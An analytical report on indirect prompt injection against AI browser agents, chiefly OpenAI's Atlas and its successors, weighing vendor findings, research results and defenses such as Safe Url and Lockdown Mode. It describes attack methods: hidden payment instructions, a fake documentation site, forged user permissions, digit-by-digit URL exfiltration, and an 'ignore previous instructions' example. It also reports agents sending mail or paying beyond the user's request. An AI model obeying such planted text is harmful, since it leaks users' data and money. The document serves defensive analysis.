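Reports from security companies sound more alarming, partly because of how they grade attacks. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, concluded that attackers were "actively" weaponizing indirect prompt injection and described 12 cases from live websites. These included separate hidden instructions for an AI to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, write an entirely positive review of a spa, and output the word "cabbage" five million times.

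Unit 42 graded hidden instructions by the harm they would cause if they worked, so it rated one to "delete your database" as critical, its highest grade. Google found comparable commands to delete all of a user's files and considered them unlikely to succeed. An AI summarizing a blog often has no database it could delete. Attempts at data destruction made up 14.2% of what Unit 42 detected, but this figure reflects what people write on their websites and is little evidence of how much data anyone lost.

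The strongest evidence of criminal intent was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. Its creators had hidden 24 injection attempts in the page, apparently to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. They used several languages, invisible text and encoded instructions, which makes a prank unlikely. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad reviewer in actual use.

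### The search for victims

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes the clearest attempt to take money from agents. Attackers set up a website posing as documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. Text hidden from human readers told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error. The page directed them to a card payment or a cryptocurrency wallet, and the attackers' code then generated a fake key.

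Zscaler built an agent that could make payments and tested it with 26 models. The agent made the payment when it ran on two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Zscaler called its results "measurable real-world impact", but it ran the tests in a sandbox with no real money and deliberately set no spending limit. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person, because the site showed the same offer to human developers.

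Later accounts can easily exaggerate this evidence. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists "financial losses" among the results of these campaigns, but Zscaler documented no loss by anyone's agent. A fake running-shoe site also appears in both Zscaler's report and Unit 42's, so adding up the vendors' cases would overstate the total.

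There is at least one lead on a much larger theft. An alert by the security company Rescana cites a LinkedIn post whose title claims that Morse code tricked AI agents into wiring $175,000 in cryptocurrency. The title alone doesn't establish what happened, or whether the agents found the message in content they were reading for somebody else.

Most of the successful attacks on record are demonstrations. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including one team that attacked Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Government evidence also includes staged attacks. The US standards agency NIST described a paper by its AI center, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, based on a public competition to hijack agents. Such work shows what a capable attacker could do, but the competitors weren't stealing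 from real victims.

Criminals seem to be preparing to use prompt injection. The security company Proofpoint found tools for indirect prompt injection on sale in underground forums and described them as "still experimental" but "explicitly not hypothetical". *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the sellers offered them by subscription. This was in July 2026, eight months after OpenAI's claim, so it is consistent with the claim having been true when OpenAI made it.

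### Few attacks or few targets

On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right about theft and fraud in November 2025. Attempts to influence what AI systems recommend were more widespread, but users rarely notice them, so they are the kind of attack least likely to produce a known victim.

But a low number of attacks doesn't show that the agent was hard to attack. Criminals also need enough targets, and the only ones in Atlas were still paying subscribers on macOS. A thief who planted instructions on a web page would have had to wait for one of them to send an agent there while signed in to a valuable account. Ordinary phishing could reach almost anyone with an email address.

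Google explained the low level of abuse in similar terms. Attackers weigh costs against benefits, and these attacks had seemed exotic and difficult. Even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expected this to change, since more capable agents are worth more to attackers, who can also use their own agents to cut costs. A better agent could therefore attract more attacks even if each were somewhat less likely to succeed.

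Low abuse still counts in favor of the launch. Early Atlas users faced less danger than its weaknesses alone would suggest, and OpenAI could learn from real use while the stakes were fairly low. That is a good argument for a limited release that the company watches closely and restricts if attacks increase, but a much weaker one for giving many more people the same access, because the growth in users would change the conditions that had kept attackers away. A later, shorter version of the explainer omits the sentence about low adoption but still advises users to limit what an agent can reach.

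## The December 2025 post and the comparison with online scams

On 22 December 2025, two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI published a post on protecting the browser's agent. The company compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Most of the post describes an effort to find attacks before criminals do, but the concession made the headlines. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar conclusion earlier that month.

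The post accompanied a security update. OpenAI had built a model that searches for prompt injections, using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. In one attack it found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation letter to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this attacking model and released it to all Atlas users.

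### What OpenAI conceded

In OpenAI's forecast that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", the word "unlikely" leaves some room for a breakthrough, and "fully" leaves a lot of room for progress. People still use payment cards, although banks have never fully solved card fraud either.

OpenAI gave little argument for the forecast beyond the comparison with scams and its expectation that adversaries would keep adapting. It came closest to a technical reason when it wrote that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging", but it didn't explain why. Such a guarantee is harder to get from the model than "challenging" suggests, but easier if the software around the model can provide it, as it did in logged-out mode.

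In the post, OpenAI expected that finding attacks and responding quickly could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time". The word "continue" implies that the risk had already fallen, but OpenAI gave no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, or for how many users had been attacked. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the updated agent catches the resignation letter attack and asks the user what to do, but this is a single example.

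Whether to use the agent depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do, so OpenAI and The Decoder could both accept that prompt injection is a permanent problem and still reach different conclusions. OpenAI acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" and treated that as a tradeoff worth making. The Decoder found it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents until someone fixes the underlying flaw.

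### From viruses to scams

OpenAI's language changed over the two months. In October, Stuckey called prompt injection unsolved and compared it to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. In November, OpenAI repeated that comparison and added one with scams to describe its own work, writing that "just like traditional scams on the web, we expect our work to be ongoing". By December, OpenAI had dropped the comparison with viruses and used the one with scams to support a claim that the problem itself would probably never go away.

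The two analogies suggest different futures for prompt injection. "Computer viruses in the early 2000s" brings to mind a bad period that people got through as software and habits improved. Online scams, however, have been around for as long as the web, and people expect to go on dealing with them.

OpenAI didn't cite any discovery that had made it more pessimistic between October and December. The strongest public evidence, the study in which Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defenses, came out before Atlas. OpenAI's advice to users also hardly changed, so the December wording may reflect greater candor more than a change of mind.

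The December post also demonstrated an attack that OpenAI's own testing had found against its browser agent. Before then, OpenAI had described its safeguards in general terms and illustrated the danger with hypothetical attacks.

### Where the comparison holds

Scammers respond to incentives, and so should people who attack agents. Suppose an attacker spends *F* dollars finding a message that works, gets it in front of *N* agents before OpenAI blocks it, fools a fraction *p* of them and takes *v* dollars each time. The attacker's expected profit is

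*N* × *p* × *v* − *F*.

If the message reaches 10,000 agents, fools 1% of them and earns $200 per victim, the attack is profitable if finding it costs less than $20,000. OpenAI's December plan aims to raise *F* by making working attacks harder to find, lower *N* by blocking them sooner, and lower *p* by training the agent to resist them. The attack can become unprofitable even if *p* never reaches zero. Banks and email providers have dealt with fraud this way, and the argument reasonably supports OpenAI's optimism.

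Like central monitoring, the plan is weaker when the attacker targets a single victim. If fooling a finance director's agent is worth $1 million to the attacker, one message with a 1% chance of success has an expected value of $10,000.

A deeper reason the comparison holds is that some attacks on agents are simply lies. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email might contain no suspicious instruction, and an agent that perfectly distinguished instructions from data still wouldn't know whether the approval was real.

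Their argument that this can't be fully fixed compares two situations. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. If the agent can't check, its input is the same in both, so it must pay with the same probability *q*. It then pays the attacker with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1 for any *q*, so making the agent more suspicious lowers one only by raising the other by the same amount.

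An agent can avoid the dilemma if it can check a claimed approval, for example by asking the user, looking it up in the company's records or requiring a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but they argue that uncheckable cases will become more common as agents act with less supervision, and that each method of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. They don't prove that such cases will always arise.

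They also tested how well lies work. They gave an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user request that didn't authorize it to send anything. An attacking model then wrote and repeatedly revised emails to get the assistant to send a reply anyway. The attacks succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with under 1% for unrefined emails. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user that granted permission. In one example, the assistant correctly identified the original email as a prompt injection, but it read the forged message in the refined version as the user's own instruction. Scammers use much the same trick when they impersonate a chief executive to get an invoice paid.

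### Where it breaks down

In an ordinary online scam, the person who loses money is usually the one who was fooled, but in prompt injection the attacker fools the agent and the user is harmed. The user who wanted an out-of-office reply hadn't been careless or greedy, and never saw the attacker's message. A closer parallel is a bank clerk handing a customer's savings to an impostor, and most people would expect the bank to take responsibility for the loss.

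The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison "misleading" for roughly this reason. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. Companies can teach people to spot phishing, but only the developer can repair the model. In The Decoder's view, equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that agents may acceptably fall for scams because people do.

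The Decoder is right that OpenAI is the one in a position to act, since it chose the model, trained it and decided what it could do. The December advice does ask users to compensate for a weakness in the product. But OpenAI devoted most of the post to its own work, so the criticism doesn't fit the post as a whole. The Decoder also separates human and technical weaknesses too sharply. A developer could, at least in principle, fix a model that mistakes an email for a command, but no fix to the model alone would let it verify that a department head it can't contact had approved a refund.

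Atlas users also shared much the same agent, whereas scammers target a varied public. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that attacks can even carry over to other companies' models. They sent the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, to assistants running on other models. The emails worked 63.3% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 89.3% on its older GPT-5.2 and 92.6% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore practice on whichever model is cheapest or least closely monitored.

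The comparison with scams obscures one advantage of defending identical agents, which is that the defender can update them all at once. OpenAI retrained one model and every Atlas user got the new version, whereas teaching the public to recognize a new fraud takes years and never reaches everyone.

The last difference is that an agent has nothing to lose. Willison made this point about the trusted colleague in October, and it also applies to scams, since fear of losing their savings or their job makes people careful. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give an example in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security. A drive-through customer orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the cash drawer. They write that no worker would do it, but language models do. The Berkman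 Klein Center's summary of the essay (2026) quotes their conclusion that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

The cash-drawer order is cruder than the attacks that now worry OpenAI, which reported in March 2026 that models had become less vulnerable to bare commands. But models and people have somewhat different weaknesses. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents on scams with and without added prompt injections. On one measure of vulnerability, OpenAI's GPT-6 did best of the base models against plain social engineering, but its score worsened from 16.9% to 42.5% when the attacker added injections. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because detecting the injection made it more defensive. These results suggest that prompt injection is not just another scam, since being good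 at resisting one did not make a model good at resisting the other.

### Whether finding more attacks makes an agent safer

OpenAI's December plan depends on a loop in which an automated attacker finds an attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it, and the attacker tries again. The attacker can propose an injection, run it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning before revising the injection. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker should learn faster than theirs. OpenAI reported that its attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

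Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted a skeptic, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who said that such work catches obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer boundaries around what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

A November 2026 report seems to give a more specific reason for doubt. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of successful attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran two published tools that find attacks by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected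 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

He and colleagues then trained copies of each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model imitate correct behavior. They tried three unfamiliar attacks on every copy, using 40 new tasks, and recorded how often the most successful attack worked. The last column of the table is for attacks collected by their own tool, PIPETTE-Red.

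| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four rows, but only the first gap is big. With 40 tasks, each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks in the other rows. The comparison is also between two collections of attacks, so it doesn't show that training left an agent worse off than no training.

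The explanation He and colleagues propose is that a tool rewarded for every success has little reason to stop using a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encouraged variety, but only in the wording, and the RL-Hammer paper had reported that its tool could meet this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such attacks may have learned to resist only a few tricks.

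PIPETTE-Red sorts successful attacks by strategy and earns an extra reward for finding a new strategy. Its collection was the largest of the three for both models, and training on it gave the best defense in every row of the table. So a large number of attacks isn't harmful in itself. The better defense seems to come from the variety of attacks, although the collections also differed in other ways.

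OpenAI's attacker could have the same weakness, since it also learns from its successes. The problem may be milder for two reasons. OpenAI keeps retraining the agent, so a trick should stop earning rewards once the agent has learned to resist it, whereas the tools in the study attacked a model that never changed. OpenAI also says its attacker has found strategies that were new to its testers. But the number of attacks found, or of hours spent looking, is weak evidence of how many remain. The success rate of attacks unlike those in the training set would be more convincing. OpenAI gave no such rate in December, though it published attack rates for later models.

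It would also help to know how the training affected the model's performance on ordinary tasks. In the study, imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to 15%, even with no attacker present. He and colleagues largely avoided this loss with a more elaborate training method, which also cut a persistent attacker's success rate against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 92.5% to 10%. This strongly supports continued training, though the attacker still succeeded on four of the 40 tasks.

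Training a model to resist injected commands can also make it more likely to go beyond the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist such commands, on tasks where the user had asked only for a summary. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Meta-SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the model it was built from. It replied almost as often to emails that made no such claim, so the training hadn't made it more susceptible to false claims of authority in particular.

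### A worker who will sometimes be fooled

OpenAI's fullest answer to these doubts came on 11 March 2026, in its post on designing agents to resist prompt injection. OpenAI kept the comparison with social engineering, but it now likened the agent to a customer service employee rather than, as in December, to a member of the public who might fall for a scam.

In OpenAI's example, a company lets an employee give refunds and gift cards to customers whose deliveries arrive late or damaged. Some customers lie, perhaps by claiming that an earlier refund never came through, and some make threats. The company gives the employee rules but assumes that someone will eventually get around them. It therefore has a computer system that flags likely phishing emails and limits how much the employee can refund, even if the employee believes every lie.

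This version answers much of The Decoder's objection, because the employer sets the limits in such a company and nobody would expect its customers to protect it from fraud. OpenAI advises developers who build AI models into their software to ask what controls a human would have in the same position and to implement them.

It also adds a protection missing from the December plan. Finding attacks, blocking them and training against them all make attacks succeed less often, while a fixed limit reduces what the attacker gains from each success (*v* in the formula above). The limit protects even a victim whom the attacker has singled out and attacks only once.

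OpenAI was more hopeful about models in March than its use of "ever" in December had suggested. It expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but added that using one wouldn't always be feasible or worth the cost. More intelligence should help with the restructuring email in the November section, where a careful reader might wonder why an employee's address has to go to an unfamiliar website. It would help much less with the refund request, because the agent lacks the information it needs.

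### Why recognizing malicious text is so hard

Companies often filter the text an agent receives, a practice OpenAI calls "AI firewalling". OpenAI doubted these filters because recognizing a well-developed attack is as hard as recognizing a lie.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments illustrate the difficulty. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, about a supplier agreement, the first email said that company policy had "pre-authorized" the reader's email assistant to send acknowledgments, and the second said only that an automated reply would be fine. They then tested whether two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could distinguish the emails that claimed authority from the ones that didn't. A standard measure is the chance that a filter gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email that claims authority than to one that doesn't,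 so guessing would score 0.5. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59.

The test was deliberately hard because the filters were given only the email, and whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user said to the assistant. But a filter placed between the agent and the outside world often lacks that information too.

Filters do better against familiar attacks. When He and colleagues used standard attacks on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PIGuard cut the average success rate from 33% to 3%. But the agent completed only 34% of its users' tasks with the filter, compared with 44% without it. He and colleagues attribute such losses to filters that discard a whole document when they flag it, including the parts the user needs. A filter is therefore worth having against the crude attacks that make up most of what researchers have found on the web, as long as nobody relies on it to stop skillful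 deception.

### From source to sink

Even when OpenAI can't tell that text is malicious, it can look at what the text could cause. One way to do this is source-sink analysis, which OpenAI describes as a more traditional security technique. An engineer lists the sources, through which an attacker can influence the system, and the sinks, where that influence can do harm. The engineer then works out which sources can affect which sinks, and breaks or guards those connections by securing at least one end of each.

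For the agent that summarizes unread email, the source is the inbox, which is hard to secure because the agent's job is to read email from strangers. The sink is the ability to send a message. A developer could remove that ability, make the agent ask the user before sending, or restrict it to certain recipients. None of these options requires the developer to decide whether a particular email is deceptive.

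OpenAI's main example of a guarded sink is Safe Url, which it had explained in more detail in January. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) starts from the fact that a URL can carry information as well as a destination. If an attacker persuades the agent to open a URL with the user's email address added to the end, the attacker's server records the email address. The agent doesn't have to send a message, and loading an image can be enough.

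OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites as an insufficient defense because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an address on a trusted site can lead to the attacker's. A strict list would also produce many warnings, and people who see too many click through them without thinking.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts. If an address is in the index, it probably doesn't contain one user's secrets, so the agent may open it automatically. If it isn't, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. The check doesn't depend on whether the page or the agent's reasoning looks suspicious, so a clever lie doesn't affect it.

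An attacker may still be able to leak a little data through addresses that pass the test. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, discusses attacks in which each of several fixed addresses stands for one character. For example, an attacker could publish ten pages, one for each digit, and wait for the crawler to index them. An agent that then made six visits to those pages in the right order would reveal a six-digit password reset code without opening an unknown address. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session. That would block the attack for any code with a repeated digit, but an attacker could publish a separate page for each digit in each position, 60 in all. Rehberger acknowledges that some leakage would remain and that he hadn't recently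 tested whether OpenAI already had such a measure.

Another concern in the blog is that a safeguard of this kind protects only the products that use it, and some developers at OpenAI may not know about it. In March, OpenAI listed Atlas, Deep Research, Canvas and ChatGPT's apps as having Safe Url or a similar safeguard.

OpenAI says Safe Url is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but that it doesn't make the page trustworthy or keep the page from misleading the agent.

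It also wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, which contained no secret, went to the user's own chief executive, and could be sent from the user's ordinary mail site. A limit like the one on refunds wouldn't help much either, because the harm from a refund depends on its size, while a single resignation letter is enough to do harm. The remaining option is to guard the sink by asking the user to approve the message. Someone who had requested an out-of-office reply would almost certainly refuse to send a resignation letter, though they might approve a subtler message without reading it closely. OpenAI wrote in December that agents "are designed to ask" before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, but this protects the user less if asking depends on the same model that the attacker has misled.

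## Lockdown Mode, risk labels and the end of Atlas

By March 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to assume that an agent will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage it can do. It had already acted on this idea in February by introducing an optional ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode and a standard warning label for riskier features. By the end of August, it had closed Atlas and given its agents several new ways to access users' accounts. The setting and the labels fit OpenAI's admissions about prompt injection fairly well, but the wider access is harder to reconcile with them.

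### What Lockdown Mode turns off

On 13 February, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for organizations on its enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 4 June, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

Lockdown Mode reduces the ways ChatGPT can contact the outside world. A help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the main changes:

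- ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored.
- It can't fetch images from the web, and may not show images in ordinary answers.
- Agent mode and deep research, a feature that writes long reports from many web sources, don't work at all.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, can't use the network.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyze, though users can still upload their own.

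When ChatGPT visits a live page, the page's address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads cached copies instead, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This is stricter than Safe Url, which allows live visits to indexed pages. Rehberger's trick of spelling out a secret through visits to a series of indexed pages should also fail, because the attacker's server receives no visits.

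None of this depends on the model spotting an attack. But a stored copy of a page includes any instructions an attacker hid in the original, and these still enter the model's input. OpenAI acknowledges that they could affect how ChatGPT behaves or make its answer wrong.

The rules for connected apps, such as email or a company's document store, are looser. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks both live access to outside services and actions that change something in them when either conflicts with its protections. In larger organizations, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them against enabling actions whose effects an attacker could see.

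### One attack with the mode off and on

Suppose a manager uploads a spreadsheet of salaries and asks ChatGPT whether the team is paid less than the market rate. One of the pages ChatGPT reads contains hidden instructions to open a web address with the salaries added to the end and to report a market rate 20% below the real one.

With Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT reads the live page. The model may ignore the hidden text, as OpenAI has trained it to, and Safe Url may catch the unfamiliar address. If both fail, the attacker's server receives the salaries. The manager may also get the wrong market rate.

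With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT may read the same page from the cache, with the hidden text intact. If the text fools the model again and the model tries to open the attacker's address, the salaries don't reach the attacker, because OpenAI has no stored copy of an address the model just made up and ChatGPT can't send a live request. But ChatGPT can show the manager the false market rate without a live request, so the manager could still believe it and turn down a raise that someone deserved.

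In the unread-email example, a personal user with Lockdown Mode on couldn't start agent mode. An employee might be less safe, because if an administrator had allowed an email app to read messages and send them anywhere, the attacker could again get the tax documents out.

### Who is supposed to need it

In February, OpenAI wrote that Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users" and was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. By June, OpenAI was describing a broader audience of people who want a more conservative ChatGPT when they work with sensitive information, potentially including anyone who has uploaded a medical letter.

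Stuckey wrote in a June post that Lockdown Mode isn't for everyone and removes some functionality, but that the tradeoff is worthwhile for people who face elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

There's a reasonable case for this advice. An attacker is more likely to single out a finance director than someone planning a holiday, and OpenAI's monitoring is least useful against an attack aimed at one person. The holiday planner would lose live prices, deep research and the agent to guard against an attack that probably won't happen. But this case depends on most people being unlikely targets, and ChatGPT's ordinary settings might still fail to protect someone who was targeted.

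Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, reasoned that if people at high risk need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings might not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. He was otherwise pleased with the mode, because it fits his account of what makes data theft possible. An attacker needs a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these prevents the theft, and he thinks the ability to send information out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also liked that the restrictions don't rely on an AI system's judgment, since an attacker could subvert that as well.

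OpenAI came close to conceding this when it wrote that Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely where OpenAI "can't provide strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Someone who uses those features with the mode off therefore has no such guarantee. But Willison's word "robust" could mean something weaker than a guarantee, and ordinary ChatGPT is trained to resist prompt injection and has monitors and Safe Url. How well these defenses work against a skilled attacker has to be tested and can't be inferred from the existence of Lockdown Mode.

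According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Check Point found a flaw in ordinary ChatGPT that let a single malicious prompt leak a user's messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge. OpenAI fixed it on 20 February, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode, and there's no evidence that anyone exploited it.

In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point had found a way to get data out despite Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had since fixed the flaw. OpenAI had warned of "newly discovered techniques" and had never promised that the mode offered complete protection.

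Flaws like these are ordinary software bugs, and in one respect they're easier to deal with than a model's vulnerability to prompt injection. As Willison noted of SQL injection, programmers can completely correct a mistake in a fixed rule. But someone honest has to find the mistake before an attacker does.

Users can also switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes the mode more practical, since someone can keep private files in locked chats and shop in an unlocked one. But users who want the agent enough can also turn off the protection. And because the mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, private details from a locked chat might still appear in an unlocked one.

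### The "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI's February announcement also introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for what it called a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent, Codex. The company said some features that use a network introduce risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the most common of these risks is prompt injection.

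OpenAI provides labeled features "outside of the standard representations and warranties" that it makes for its generally available services. These are contractual promises about what a product is and does, so a customer who turns on a labeled feature has fewer promises to rely on if something goes wrong. OpenAI advises people to turn on these features only if they understand the extra risk and are comfortable with it.

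OpenAI said it would remove a label once it determined that security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". Since the company expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, it must have some acceptable level of risk in mind, but it hasn't attached a number to it or given outsiders any say in the decision. Users would therefore learn little from a label's removal except that OpenAI had become more confident.

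It's also hard to find out which features have a label, because OpenAI's help page gives only one example, the setting that lets Codex use the internet. In mid-2026, the guide to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* had labels on two more features. One was a setting that lets Codex use websites without asking for confirmation. The other was access to the user's browser history, which can include internal company addresses and search terms. Codex has to request that access each time.

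The guide put no risk label on the extension's main purpose, which is to let Codex read and act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail and Salesforce. OpenAI's help pages for its other new browsers don't put one on signing in either, though labels may appear on the products' own screens. Still, the guide suggests that OpenAI treats a signed-in agent as normal as long as it asks before visiting a new site, and reserves the label for turning off that request.

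Much therefore depends on what the user is asked to approve. Codex asks the user to approve a whole website, so someone who approves Gmail has approved an inbox full of messages from strangers. The tax-document attack could begin right after the user clicks "allow".

### The end of Atlas

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas. The browser was due to stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. The announcement came near the end of *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), which was mainly about ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project across a user's apps and files. OpenAI wrote that its new browsing features built on what it had learned from Atlas. Tsai's *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas* quotes James Sun of OpenAI thanking users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser".

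Press coverage gives business reasons for the closure of Atlas. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* says Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, reportedly told staff that the company had become distracted and that "fragmentation has been slowing us down". OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in one desktop app. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) also explains the closure as consolidation by a company trying to catch up with Anthropic.

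None of these accounts supports the idea that the closure was a belated response to prompt injection. Neither does Hall's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* or TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. The Next Web mentions that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' credentials, but presents this as a sign of how risky such products are, not as the reason for the closure. On its retirement page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI mentions security only to explain why people shouldn't keep using a discontinued browser that may stop receiving updates.

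The strongest evidence against a security motive for ending Atlas is that OpenAI listed "account login support" among the improvements in its replacement. A company that had decided signed-in browser agents were too dangerous wouldn't call that an improvement.

### Three places to browse

Three products took over the work of Atlas, and they differ in which accounts an agent can reach.

The Chrome extension gives an agent the most access from the start because it works in the user's regular Chrome profile, with whatever accounts are already open there. Neowin dates its release to 7 May, four weeks before Lockdown Mode began to reach personal accounts. In July, OpenAI updated the extension to let people also use ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar.

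The ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser keeps its own cookies, so it starts with no accounts signed in. Users can sign in to sites there. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when the user already has a session open in Chrome.

The cloud browser runs on a remote computer at OpenAI and also starts with no accounts. In July, OpenAI wrote that the browser wouldn't accept credentials, sign in to websites or complete payments, and that a task would stop if a site required any of these. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

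Several limits from the launch of Atlas didn't survive the move.

| | Atlas agent at launch | OpenAI's agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Couldn't download files | Can start downloads in the built-in browser, and may ask before saving |
| Other software | Couldn't open other apps or the computer's files | Can work in desktop apps and with local files if the user allows it |
| Memories | Couldn't read ChatGPT's memories | Codex can use its saved memories in Chrome if the user has them turned on |
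| Existing logins | Could use them unless the user chose logged-out mode | Can use them through the Chrome extension, but not in the other two browsers |
| An absent user | Was supposed to pause on certain sensitive sites | Keeps working in the cloud browser until it needs the user |

More people can use these agents too. OpenAI released the new desktop app for Windows as well as macOS, and made ChatGPT Work available in it on every plan, including the free one. The small number of targets probably helped keep criminals away from Atlas, but that number is now growing.

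ChatGPT Work can also start a task in response to an event, without a new request from the user. One of OpenAI's examples is updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. With a trigger like this, an attacker's email could start the agent, whereas the attacker in the unread-email attack had to wait for the user to ask for a summary.

### What protects the new browsers

OpenAI explains the cloud browser's protections most carefully. When an agent reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a form. The user's input goes straight to the remote browser, and the model never receives the username or password. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a separate review model first checks the request for signs of phishing.

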